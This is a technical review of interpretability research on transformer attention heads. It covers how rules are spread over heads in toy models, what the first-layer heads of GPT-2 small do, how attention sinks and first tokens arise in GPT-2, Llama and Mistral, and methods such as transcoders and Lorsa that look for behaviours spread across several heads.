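The trained model encoded four of the rules in single heads and spread the fourth rule in the table over all four heads. This is much tidier than the models of May 2023, in which every rule involved at least two heads. Mathwin and colleagues note that the trained heads didn't strictly follow the hand-built scheme, since they didn't always attend fully to 0. The researchers didn't investigate the mechanism further.

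Partial attention could carry information, because two heads that attend to 0 in different proportions can produce many mixtures of their outputs. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reported something similar in a small transformer, where second-layer heads gave the correct token only about 80% of their attention on average, and their combined effect on the output wasn't the sum of their individual effects. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the heads act in superposition.

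The count of four rules in single heads also depends on the test. Mathwin and colleagues say that a head encodes a rule if the model still gives the rule's output the highest logit whichever other heads they remove. They test this on texts in which the rule applies. In the two-head conditional algorithm, head 0 would pass for every rule, because head 1 writes nothing when the text contains a 0. But without head 1, the model would predict 4 after every 1, even in texts without a 0. So a rule that seems to be encoded in one head could still need another head to stop the model from applying it in the wrong texts.

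### Giving each rule its own head

Mathwin and colleagues then tried to separate the rules by training a replacement for the attention layer, which they call a gated attention block. Each head in the block has a normal attention pattern and a set of gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the attention weights. A head can read from a source position to a destination position only if the gate for that pair is above 0.

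The block calculates the gates in much the same way as attention scores. Each head has two extra sets of learned weights, which turn the vector at each position into a query gate and a key gate. In these experiments, each was a single number. For destination d and source s,

gate(d,s) = (query gate at d) × (key gate at s), with negative results set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

Unlike attention weights, the gates don't have to sum to one, so a head can close all of them.

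A penalty during training discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of positions:

penalty = (sum over heads of gate^0.6)^(1/0.6)

The penalty is 1 if one head has a gate of 1 and the rest are closed, about 1.59 if two heads each have a gate of 0.5, and about 2.52 if four heads each have a gate of 0.25. The gates add up to 1 in all three cases, but the penalty is larger when more heads share because its exponent is below one.

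The block could avoid the penalty by making every gate tiny and its value and output weights huge, so Mathwin and colleagues fixed the scale of those weights. They also doubled the number of heads from four to eight so that each of the five rules could have its own head. They trained the block to reproduce the original layer's output while keeping the penalty low.

After training, each of the five rules was in a single head. For example, the model still predicted 9 after "0 … 4" with every head except the first removed. The method also worked on a model with two heads and three rules, on one with three heads and four rules, and on models with hand-set weights.

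The result shows that a larger layer can do the same job without sharing rules between heads. The new block only has to match the original layer's outputs and may use a different method, so this doesn't establish that the original stored five separate features. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study this closely. They also didn't compare the block extensively with an ordinary eight-head layer or with a gated one trained without the penalty, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came simply from having more heads.

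Applying the method to a language model would raise further problems:

- In the toy models, the researchers knew the rules in advance and could check whether each had its own head. Nobody has such a list for a language model.
- The strength of the penalty matters. When it was too high, the block learned no rules, and when it was too low, the rules stayed spread out.
- The penalty applies only when heads read from the same source at the same destination. It may not separate heads that cooperate by attending to different sources, as in Greenspan and Wynroe's model, or heads in different layers.

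A commenter on the post described a case the penalty can't resolve. Suppose three tasks each require copying more information than one head can carry, and three heads handle them in pairs: heads 1 and 2 for the first task, 2 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 1 for the third. Six heads could give each task its own pair. But two heads would still have to read from the same source for every task, so the penalty is the same for both arrangements and doesn't push training toward separate pairs.

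### Models that are not sets of skip-trigrams

Apart from the five artificial heads, these experiments on shared source tokens treat skip-trigrams as the units a layer stores. Critics of Elhage and colleagues' description of one-layer transformers object that these models can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. In their counterexample, the only possible strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model has to predict the final T or F from the first three letters.

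The third letter is always Q, so it gives no information. Neither does the first or second letter alone, because each is followed by T in one string and by F in another. A set of skip-trigrams adds up a contribution from each earlier letter. Let a, b, c and d be how much the letters A, B, C and D favour T over F. The four strings require:

- a + c > 0 and b + d > 0
- a + d < 0 and b + c < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + c + d > 0, while adding the two in the second gives a + b + c + d < 0. No set of skip-trigrams can therefore satisfy all four conditions, even if the contributions depend on position.

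Two attention heads can solve the task:

| Text | First head | Second head | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | Attends to C, raises T | Attends to A, writes nothing | T |
| A D Q | Attends to D, raises F | Attends to A, writes nothing | F |
| B C Q | Attends to B, writes nothing | Attends to C, raises F | F |
| B D Q | Attends to B, writes nothing | Attends to D, raises T | T |

The first head contains the rule "if C came earlier and the current token is Q, predict T", but B switches this rule off by taking all the head's attention. The second head contains the opposite rule, which A switches off. We can't tell what either head does with C from its score for C alone, because what it does also depends on the other tokens in the text.

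One reply to the objection is that this is still competition between skip-trigrams. In biology, a protein may tend to bind to several others, and a stronger partner can block a weaker one. Even if we know all these tendencies, we still have to work out which partner binds. Similarly, skip-trigrams would correctly describe a head's weights without fully describing its behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how often one token blocks another in trained models. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found signs of such blocking in more than a quarter of the first-layer attention features they examined in GPT-2 small.

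The objection also explains why the researchers at Anthropic initially misunderstood their own model. They had counted more skip-trigrams than heads, but their count missed that the trained model was using the softmax to make one token switch off another's effect. A commenter on Greenspan and Wynroe's post called the episode a cautionary tale. When a model's algorithm doesn't match the units we chose, the model may not be squeezing in more than it has room for, and we may not have understood the algorithm yet.

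The same mistake can happen with neurons. One toy model seemed to use computation in superposition to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to noise that mixed its inputs together and affected the answers it was trained to give. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

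Attention patterns alone can't settle the matter either. In *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods*, Wen et al. (2023) studied transformers that process nested brackets. They proved that the attention pattern of a single layer can be nearly random without changing what the network does, and they found that ordinary training leads to very different solutions. So even if two heads seem to share a rule in one model, another model trained on the same data may divide the work differently.

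### The head for the shared token

In the skip-trigram experiments with a shared source, the token 0 is the obvious candidate for a dedicated head, because every rule depends on it. In the conditional algorithm, head 1 attends to 0 whenever 0 is present, as a dedicated head would, but it writes nothing when it does, so it fails the fourth condition for dedication. The head affects the output only when 0 is absent. A researcher who removed it and tested the model on texts containing 0 would see no change and could wrongly conclude that the head has nothing to do with 0.

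In Mathwin and colleagues' four-head model, no head is dedicated to 0, because all four contribute to at least one rule that starts with it. The destination tokens come closer to having dedicated heads. For four of the five, a single head could complete the rule alone, although it might still need other heads to suppress its output when 0 is absent.

A source token can have its own head more easily if the head should produce the same output at every destination that attends to the token. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B may be close to this case. The idioms with "keep" need either several heads or help from the direct path, even in a layer with spare heads.

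## What first-layer heads do in trained language models

The most direct way to look for a dedicated head in a real language model is to examine every head in its first layer. One researcher did this by hand for GPT-2 small, using only the weights, so the results don't depend on which texts are chosen.

### The twelve heads of GPT-2 small

The method separates each input vector into a token part and a position part. In GPT-2, the two parts mostly occupy different dimensions. About 55 of the 768 dimensions carry mainly position, about 670 carry mainly the token, and the remaining 40 or so carry little of either. Deleting the token information from the 30 dimensions that matter most for position slightly improved the model's predictions.

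Queries and keys are then each the sum of four parts (token, position and two biases), so each score has 16 terms. The eight that involve a key-side bias add the same amount to every source's score, so only the other eight affect attention.

The researcher approximated normalisation by using an average value for the position's share of the scaling factor when studying tokens, and an average value for the token's share when studying positions. In a worked example, the approximate scores were consistently 0.5 to 1 too low, but this hardly changes where the head attends because the error is nearly the same for every source.

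In most heads, the position terms favour recent text. In head 0, for example, the bias terms alone make the score for position 500 more than 20 higher than the score for position 150, a difference of about 0.06 per position. A source token about 100 positions closer would therefore outscore one whose token-table entry is 6 higher.

The token tables suggest the following jobs:

| Heads | Apparent job | Detail |
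|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7 | Completing split words | Attend from a later piece of a word to its beginning, usually just before it |
| 6 | Completing unusual names and code | Attends from "rexian" to "Phy" in "Phyrexian", for example |
| 1, 5, 10 | Finding earlier copies of the current token | Head 10 also attends from personal pronouns to the person they refer to |
| 0, 2, 8 | Finding context words | Attend to words on a related subject |
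| 11 | Perhaps finding context words | Strongest for gaming, fiction and technology |
| 9 | Unclear | Attends to moderately related words but not to close ones |

Context words can clarify an ambiguous piece of a word. The token " Aber" occurs almost only in "Abercrombie", a clothing retailer, and "Aberforth", a Harry Potter character. Head 2 attends from this token to words that would distinguish the two.

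Heads 0, 2 and 8 divide the vocabulary roughly by subject. Head 0 has its most distinctive scores for sport and programming, head 2 for fiction and geography, and head 8 for cars and drugs, but several heads can respond to the same word. Heads 3, 4 and 7 overlap even more. When one of them finds the beginning of a split word, another usually does too.

Head 9 almost never favours a copy of the current token, which ranks on average 49,125th out of 50,257 possible sources. Its scores are highest for tokens whose embeddings have a similarity of about 0.5 to the current one, and fall sharply above that. The researcher guessed that the head picks up the scope of a text. For example, an earlier " Tunis" would suggest that an article mentioning " Winnipeg" is about the world and not just local news.

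### The nearest thing to a single-token head

Head 11 has the most striking connection to a single token. For each destination token, the researcher measured how much the scores vary across all possible sources. The variance for " Edition" (capitalized, with a leading space) was around 100, and the next highest was around 50. Lower-case " edition" ranked the sources in a similar order, but its variance was unremarkable.

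This is weak evidence for an "Edition head". The standard deviation of the scores is about 10 for " Edition" and 7 for the runner-up, a ratio of only about 1.4. Many other tokens related to games and fiction also have a high variance in this head. The variance also measures only how sharply the head distinguishes between sources when the current token is " Edition", not whether it writes anything special there.

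Head 7's table gives " in" as a source a high score from every destination token, 15.2 on average. But the head also has bias terms that depend only on the source token, and across the vocabulary these more than offset such general preferences. A researcher who looked only at the table would probably overestimate how much attention " in" receives, and might think the head is dedicated to it.

### A check with exact normalisation

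In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda and colleagues kept the exact normalisation factor in every term. Their six terms correspond to the eight above, with the two query biases merged. They found that in head 7 the source-token bias falls as tokens become more common, with a rank correlation of −0.68. This is consistent with the bias working against a common word such as " in".

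Kamoda and colleagues tested which heads join split words and names by fixing a destination token and ranking all 50,257 source tokens by their table entries. They then scored how near the top the ranking placed the tokens that most often come just before the destination in web text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Head | Average score | Job according to the reading by hand |
|---|---|---|
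| 7 | 0.88 | Split words |
| 11 | 0.81 | Perhaps context |
| 6 | 0.79 | Unusual names and code |
| 0 | 0.73 | Context |
| 4 | 0.69 | Split words |
| 3 | 0.63 | Split words |
| 10 | 0.62 | Copies |
| 2 | 0.55 | Context |
| 8 | 0.44 | Context |
| 1 | 0.40 | Copies |
| 9 | 0.40 | Unclear |
| 5 | 0.29 | Copies |

The two analyses mostly agree. All four heads for split words and names score above chance, and heads 1 and 5 score below it. Head 11 is the exception, since it scores higher than three of the four heads that are supposed to complete words.

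One possible explanation is that common pairs include phrases such as "Special Edition" as well as pieces of words, so a head that links words by subject could also score well. The score also ignores position, but a head that rejoined split words would have to concentrate on the token just before. A separate analysis of GPT-2's first layer found that head 11 spreads its attention almost evenly over the whole text, whereas most other heads attend to roughly the last 30 tokens. Whether head 11 rejoins split words or links words by subject, a high average over all destination tokens counts against the idea that it exists for " Edition".

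### Heads that find copies

The separate analysis also confirmed that heads 1, 5 and 10 attend to earlier copies of the current token, but found that they do so differently:

- Head 1 attends to nearby copies, and its attention falls off exponentially with distance.
- Head 5 attends to copies throughout the text, with only a slight fall-off.
- Head 10 gives only about 25% of its attention to copies, mostly nearby ones.

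The analysis by hand had predicted that head 5 would favour the earliest copies, so the two accounts conflict on how position affects this head.

Head 5 matches each token with itself across almost the whole vocabulary. The exceptions are a few very common tokens, including the full stop, the comma and " and", which it seems to treat as a group.

What these heads write is also less specific than their attention suggests. Suppose head 5 is at "keep" and attends only to copies of "keep", including the current one. Its output is then approximately

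output ≈ c × W_O W_V (embedding of "keep" + average position vector of the copies)

where c is a normalisation factor. The token part is the same whether "keep" has occurred once or five times. Only the position part reveals that there was an earlier copy. This may help to explain why Balogh's ablation of a set of heads that included heads 1 and 5 also hurt predictions on sentences without repeated words.

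Later parts of the model can use the position part. If "keep" occurs at positions 200 and 500, head 5 at position 500 writes the average of the position vectors for 200 and 500 instead of just the one for 500. Neuron 1168 in the first layer's MLP responds to this difference, and its activation rises by about 1 when the copies are on average 100 tokens back. It tends to respond to any term that recurs about once a paragraph.

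### Memorised phrases in a smaller model

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) classified all 16 heads of a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that worsened the most. They sorted these into types of pattern, first automatically and then by hand.

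Of the eight first-layer heads, two attend to the previous token and one to the current token. Wang and colleagues call the other five multigram heads, because they help predict many memorised sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. One specialises in prepositional phrases, and another contributes to predictions after a closing quotation mark.

The multigram heads are the opposite of dedicated heads, since each stores many patterns involving different tokens. However, the category was also the default for heads that didn't fit the other types. Examining only the 1,000 worst-affected predictions could also miss a weak effect that a head has on many other predictions.

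What a first-layer head does can also change during training, so a label for it applies only to a particular stage. After 8,500 training steps, first-layer head 7 supported different memorised phrases than it did at the end of training. By 50,000 steps, removing it mainly hurt the matching of brackets and similar pairs. It had started to pass information to a second-layer head that closes brackets, and this information matters most when one pair is inside another.

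### The first token in GPT-2

The strongest candidate for special handling is the marker that many models place at the beginning of every text. It is always in the same place, and later heads use it as an attention sink. A head that singled it out could respond to three different things:

- its identity as a vocabulary entry
- its position
- the lack of any different token before it

All three normally occur together, so researchers have to change the input or the model to separate them.

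In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) did this for GPT-2 small with 300 texts of 40 tokens each from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured how much attention the first position received from the second half of each text, averaged over the heads in the later layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position | Share of the normal amount |
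|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| All query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |

In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on position and hardly at all on the token's identity. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same for the much larger GPT2-XL. Swapping the first position vector with a later one moved the sink to the later position.

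Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the effect to the first layer's MLP, which turns the first position vector into one with extremely large values in three of the 768 dimensions. Query biases in later heads align with those dimensions, so the heads attend to the first position from every position. In the forum post *The Curious Case of the bos_token*, Dial (2025) found that the largest of the three values reaches about 3,000, and attributed most of its growth to the MLP in layer 2. The accounts emphasise different MLPs, but neither involves a first-layer head that detects the marker.

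First-layer heads treat the first position differently, which Kamoda and colleagues attribute to normalisation. The first position vector has an unusually high variance, so normalisation divides the input there by a larger number. The position scores there are negative before this division, and dividing by a larger number brings them closer to zero. With invented numbers, if every source position started at −30 and normalisation divided only the first by 5, the first would score −6 and receive the most attention. All 12 heads receive the same normalised vectors, so the mechanism isn't specific to any one head. In longer texts, nearby tokens can still score higher than the first position.

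### A first token without a position vector

Models with rotary embeddings need another way to recognise the first token. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied how Meta's Llama 2 does it. They wanted to know why some models produce unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times.

Research on Llama 2 found that its first-layer heads tend to attend to any token except the current one. The first token has nothing else to attend to, so it attends to itself, which gives its output a recognisable direction. A single neuron in the first MLP can use this direction to separate first tokens from all others. Neurons in the next layer then greatly increase the length of the first token's vector, which makes it an attention sink. This happens to any token that comes first, not only the special beginning-of-sequence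 token.

These heads therefore detect when no different token comes before the current one, and long repetitions cause false detections. Suppose a text begins with five different tokens and then repeats "poem", and that each of the five has an attention score 5 higher than "poem" does. Each then gets about 148 times as much attention as one "poem". At the first "poem", about 0.1% of the attention goes to "poem". After 100 repeats, the copies together get 12%, and after 1,000 they get 57%. The head's output gradually approaches what it would be if "poem" were the only token.

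Yona and colleagues proved that this happens as the number of repeats approaches infinity. Llama 2 needed about 1,000 repeats before the repeated token became a sink, and a version of Llama 3 needed about 4,000. GPT2-XL continues to attend to the first token even when all the tokens are the same, as we would expect if it relies on position vectors.

One of the researchers shared a link to this work in a comment on Dial's post. Dial compared the head to a man who tries to tell whether he is alone in a bar and gets it wrong when everyone else looks like him. Dial had not seen the problem in GPT-2 small but had not looked for it specifically.

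### A division of tokens among heads

Llama 2 doesn't rely on a single head to mark first tokens. Yona and colleagues found that for many tokens the output of one head was enough to produce the mark, but that the head depended on the token:

| First-layer head | Examples of its tokens |
|---|---|
| 30 | "keep", "server", "September", "elements" |
| 4 | "Sch", "Com", "Mar", "univers" |
| 0 | "before", "between", "without", "whether" |

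Head 4 handles mostly beginnings of words, and the list for head 0 has only 12 entries. This is the closest case in a trained language model to a clean division of destination tokens into groups. Head 30 handles "keep", but it does the same for "server" and dozens of other tokens.

The groups affect which tokens the model marks as first. When a text consisted of "Sch" followed by "Com", the model marked both as first tokens. Head 4 handles both, so at "Com" it doesn't treat "Sch" as a different token. The two tokens' vectors after the second MLP had lengths of 18.4 and 16.5, far above those of ordinary tokens.

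The division may not be clean, since more than one head might be enough to mark the same token. The grouping covers many tokens but not necessarily the whole vocabulary. Some tokens, such as "dust", didn't become sinks however often they were repeated. Yona and colleagues also report that only Llama 2 showed this first-layer attention behaviour among the models they studied, although the others had counterparts to its later neurons.

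There is also evidence that Llama 2 treats some ordinary tokens specially. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports extremely large values in the 7-billion-parameter version at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. The large values at the full stop or line break depend on the token's identity and on whether it is the first of its kind. The lack of a different token before it can't explain them.

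### Newer open models

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed the beginning-of-text marker from several newer models. They measured the percentage of heads that gave the first position more than 30% of their attention:

| Model | All layers, with marker | All layers, without | From the third layer on, with marker | From the third layer on, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
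| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 89% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 79% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 2% | 88% | 2% |

In the Llama models, the marker's identity matters only in the first two layers. After that, whichever token comes first serves as the sink.

Peng and colleagues explain this with the length of the attention output. The first token attends only to itself, while later tokens average the values of several sources, which partly cancel out. If every value vector has length 1 and a similarity of α to a common direction, the expected squared length of the output is

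α² + (1 − α²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)

At the first position, the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over four sources, the sum of the squared weights is 0.25. With α = 0.5, this gives a squared length of about 0.44 and a length of about 0.66. In Llama 3.1 8B without the marker, the length of the whole first layer's attention output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. MLPs can detect and amplify this difference.

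The signal that distinguishes first tokens comes from the causal mask and doesn't need a special head. Peng and colleagues single out head 29 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B because its output obscures this signal. When they subtracted that output, first tokens were already distinguishable in the first MLP.

An experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B supports the same explanation. Researchers put each vocabulary entry at the start of 32 texts, and nearly all entries received about the same average attention, 0.56. A few received much more or less, so a token's identity still had some influence. When the researchers prevented a later token from attending to earlier ones in the first two layers, it became a sink too. Changing the position that the rotary embedding assigned to a token had no such effect.

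Mistral is the exception: the marker's identity seems to be essential there. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because Mistral's attention covers only a limited window of recent tokens, so the first token often falls outside it. However, Yona and colleagues, using an earlier version of Mistral, turned ordinary tokens into sinks by repeating them about 1,200 times. That result is hard to explain if only the marker's identity matters, and neither study resolves the conflict.

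Even if Mistral depends on the marker's identity, it wouldn't need a head to detect the marker, because the marker's embedding is already in the residual stream at the first position, where an MLP can recognise it directly.

Training can also teach a model to use another fixed token as a sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted the same mask token at a fixed position in every training text. The mask token replaced the first token as the sink when it was near the beginning of the text, but not when it was more than about 16 tokens in. Because the mask token had the same position in every text, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its identity from the effect of its position.

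None of these studies of newer models reports a first-layer head that acts for only one token. Their aim was to explain the sink, and they didn't cover every first-layer head, so the models could contain one that went unnoticed. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is still the closest candidate in a newer model, and it responds to an apostrophe only when it comes just before the current token.

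## Whether language models spread attention behaviours over several heads

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, three heads complete split words and three find earlier copies of the current token. These heads may have separate but similar jobs, or the layer may store more behaviours than it has heads by spreading them over several heads, as some of the toy models do. To test this in trained language models, researchers have replaced a layer's heads with thousands of simpler units and checked how many of the original heads each unit draws on.

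### From a wider layer to a multitoken transcoder

In *Progress on Attention*, from April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues describe early experiments by Anthropic's interpretability team. They began by training an attention layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same output, so that each behaviour could have its own head. A penalty on each head encouraged this:

penalty = (size of the QK circuit × size of the OV circuit)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

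The size of a circuit here is the sum of its singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction. If β is 0.75 and every direction has a strength of 1, ten unrelated skip-trigrams in one head give both circuits a size of 10, so the penalty is (10 × 10)^0.75, or about 32. Putting them in ten separate heads gives a total penalty of only 10. But a copying behaviour that can match any of ten tokens and then copy any of ten others has a lower penalty in one head. The penalty there is also about 32, whereas splitting the behaviour would take a head for each of the 100 combinations, for a total penalty of 100.

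Some heads in the wider layer did implement specific skip-trigrams, and others seemed to predict whatever had followed an earlier copy of the current token, a behaviour called induction. However, the results were always messy, and the researchers couldn't get the training to work well. They turned to a simpler design, the multitoken transcoder, which takes the original layer's attention patterns as given:

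1. At each source position, an encoder reads the residual stream and calculates how active each feature is there.
2. Each feature has one learned weight per head. The transcoder uses these weights to mix the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature, which carries the feature's activation to later positions.
3. At each destination, a decoder multiplies the activation that arrives by the feature's own output vector and adds up the results for all features.

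For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 4 at "keep", a weight of 1 for head A and a weight of −0.5 for head B. If a later token's attention to "keep" is 0.8 in head A and 0.2 in head B, the mixed attention is 1 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The transcoder writes 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 times the feature's output vector at that later token.

The transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output, with a penalty on active features so that only a few are active at once. It uses the original heads' attention patterns, so it can show what information moves and where, but not why a head attends where it does.

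Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several of them mixed the heads in nearly identical proportions.

### Binding each feature to one head

To test for superposition across heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head's attention pattern. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more of them linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They call the result a "moderate update" towards superposition across heads.

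Superposition predicts this gap, since a feature that spans three heads is hard to describe using one head's attention pattern. But other arrangements could produce it too.

If two heads always attend to the same sources in the same proportions, one pattern is enough for both, because the decoder can write their combined output.

Partial redundancy is a more likely explanation. In GPT-2 small, head 1 attends to nearby copies of the current token and head 5 to copies throughout the text. Suppose that two heads like these write the same thing. A mixed feature can add their patterns, while the one-head version needs a separate feature for each head. The encoder's input comes only from the source position, which doesn't show whether a later copy will be near or far, so both features have to be active at every "keep". Two such heads double the number of active features, and three or four would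 triple or quadruple it, even though each head is easy to understand alone and the layer has no more behaviours than heads.

Polysemantic heads could explain why the one-head features looked worse. If a head attends to the same token for several unrelated reasons, a feature bound to that head must attend to the token in all of those cases. A feature that combines heads can cancel the unwanted attention by subtracting another head's pattern. Subtraction was common in the trained transcoders, where many features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what this pattern is for. A single head can't attend negatively, but two heads can have that effect if they write opposite vectors.

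The one-head version may also be harder to train, since it has fewer adjustable weights and training must assign every feature to a head. A useful control would run the same comparison on a layer built so that each behaviour is in a single head. If the one-head version still needed more features, part of the gap would come from the method. *Progress on Attention* describes no such control, and it presents its results as comparable to preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

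### Sharing across layers

The same report presents evidence that attention features span layers as well as heads. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined for the same error.

Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence of representations that cross layers. It is weaker evidence that two layers jointly carry out one behaviour, because a value vector holds what a head reads at a source position, before attention moves it. Both layers read from the same residual stream, so anything that stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10, such as the token's identity, can appear in both sets of values. The joint autoencoder can represent it with one feature, while the separate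 autoencoders need one each. If nearly every feature appeared in both layers, this overlap alone would halve the count, even if the layers attended from different positions for different purposes.

The choice of layers probably increased the overlap. The researchers picked layers 4 and 10 because these had the clearest induction heads, which tend to copy the same kind of information.

### Thousands of heads with one output direction each

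Another method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), lets the replacement units learn where to attend. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa replaces an attention layer with thousands of heads whose OV circuits have rank one, so each head reads along one direction and writes along one direction. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output.

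| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads that share query and key weights | 64 | 128 |

He and colleagues kept the QK circuits at the full dimension of the original heads, because reducing it made the results much worse. They saved parameters instead by making groups of Lorsa heads share query and key weights. The weights Lorsa learns differ from the original ones. When it learned them from a random start, it left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the researchers fixed them to the original values.

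Some of the resulting units look dedicated to a token. In Pythia-160M, one responds when the previous token is "make", and another performs induction only for "you". However, the method encourages such narrow units. Luger and colleagues point out that methods with one-dimensional outputs have to split a copying behaviour into many features, so a single original head that copies any token could become one Lorsa unit for "you", another for last names and so on.

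To find out where the units came from, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributed to the output of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted the smallest number of original heads that together accounted for more than 90% of a unit:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
|---|---|
| One | About 1/2 |
| Two | About 1/4 |
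| Three | About 1/8 |
| More than three | About 1/8 |

By this criterion, about half of the units span several heads, but the paper's main text gives the share as about 25%. The lower figure would fit the share of units that need three or more heads, though He and colleagues don't explain the difference. They saw no clear trend across layers, so the first layer doesn't stand out, but they don't give a separate figure for it.

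The count can be the same for very different cases. A unit that gets 88% of its output from one head and 3% from each of four others needs two heads to pass 90%, as does a unit that gets 50% from each of two heads.

Even an equal split can come from heads that work separately. The unit for "you" draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which are both among the model's clearest induction heads. They seem to have the same general function, and each seems to supply part of the output for "you".

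The results may also depend on how training begins. Most Lorsa heads ended up inactive, which *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes partly to random initialisation, because it does not reflect that real attention outputs occupy only some of the available directions. The paper instead assigns each group of Lorsa heads to one original head, copies that head's query and key weights, and starts the group in the directions that the head uses. This sharply reduced the number of inactive parameters and improved the reconstruction. This initialisation might also keep more units within one original head, so the count is worth repeating with it.

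### A search that found cooperation instead

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) looked for superposition across heads in a trained model and didn't find it. They studied how models complete factual statements such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They chose this task because a model probably stores more kinds of facts than it has heads, so it would benefit from using heads in combination.

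They had in mind a scheme like the hand-built one in which two heads store three rules, but with a kind of fact in place of each rule. This works only if the relation in the question, such as "country of", determines which heads extract information about the subject.

The relation had too little influence for that. In Pythia-2.8b, some heads read the subject and extracted the same attributes whatever the question was. For example, one raised "basketball" significantly even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read the relation and raised many possible answers, whatever the subject was. The correct answer won because both kinds of head supported it. With invented numbers, the Colosseum example works like this:

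| | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "Colosseum" | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Head that reads "country of" | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Sum | +6 | +3 | +3 |

Some heads did both jobs, and MLPs also raised the scores of many answers that fitted the relation. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to add up several simple, independent contributions because this takes fewer steps than working out the exact answer in one place. They compare it to testing whether a number is divisible by 6 by giving it one point if it is divisible by 2 and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracting 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 get a positive total.

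Cooperation like this could also inflate the Lorsa count. A unit that wrote in the direction of "Italy" might draw on both heads in the table and count as spread over two, although we can understand each head separately. Cooperation is a less natural explanation for the transcoder result. The two heads read different source tokens, so each contribution could have its own feature with its own head.

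The null result is evidence against only one scheme in one task. Chughtai and colleagues used 106 prompts covering ten relations, looked only briefly at other models and focused on direct effects on the prediction. The heads they describe are in the middle and later layers, so the result provides little evidence about a first layer, where no earlier layer could have retrieved a fact about the Colosseum for a head to use.

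They also suggest that superposition could explain why models have several heads that seem to do the same thing, and others that work against them. For instance, in sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the correct name and those that suppress it might be parts of one unit. McDougall and colleagues' analysis makes this less likely for the suppressing heads, since copy suppression accounts for most of what one of them, head 10.7, does in ordinary text.

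### What a confirmed example would look like

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attentional features span several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. Several of them, including Adam Jermyn, had worked on *Progress on Attention*, which expressed more confidence that superposition across heads exists.

The two statements are compatible because they rest on different standards of evidence. A transcoder can show that thousands of features fit the data better when they combine heads, without showing what any particular group of heads is doing. Luger and colleagues want one case that researchers can follow in detail. They describe two forms it could take:

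- A behaviour is hard to understand from any single head, but becomes clear when we look at several heads that together attend from one token to another.
- Several heads each have a clear function where they are most active, and their weaker activity together carries another behaviour that none of them shows alone.

Something similar to the second form occurs in neurons. Earlier researchers found a feature for Hebrew text hidden in the weak activations of many neurons, each of which seemed to respond to something else.

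The heads that Claude Haiku 3.5 uses to track line width produce a complex behaviour together, but they aren't an example of attention-head superposition because each one makes sense individually. By the same standard, the two induction heads behind the "you" unit and the heads that complete facts wouldn't count either. Luger and colleagues also doubt whether the toy models, including Anthropic's own, show something that happens in real heads. If researchers confirmed an example in a real model, they could try to reproduce it in the next toy model.

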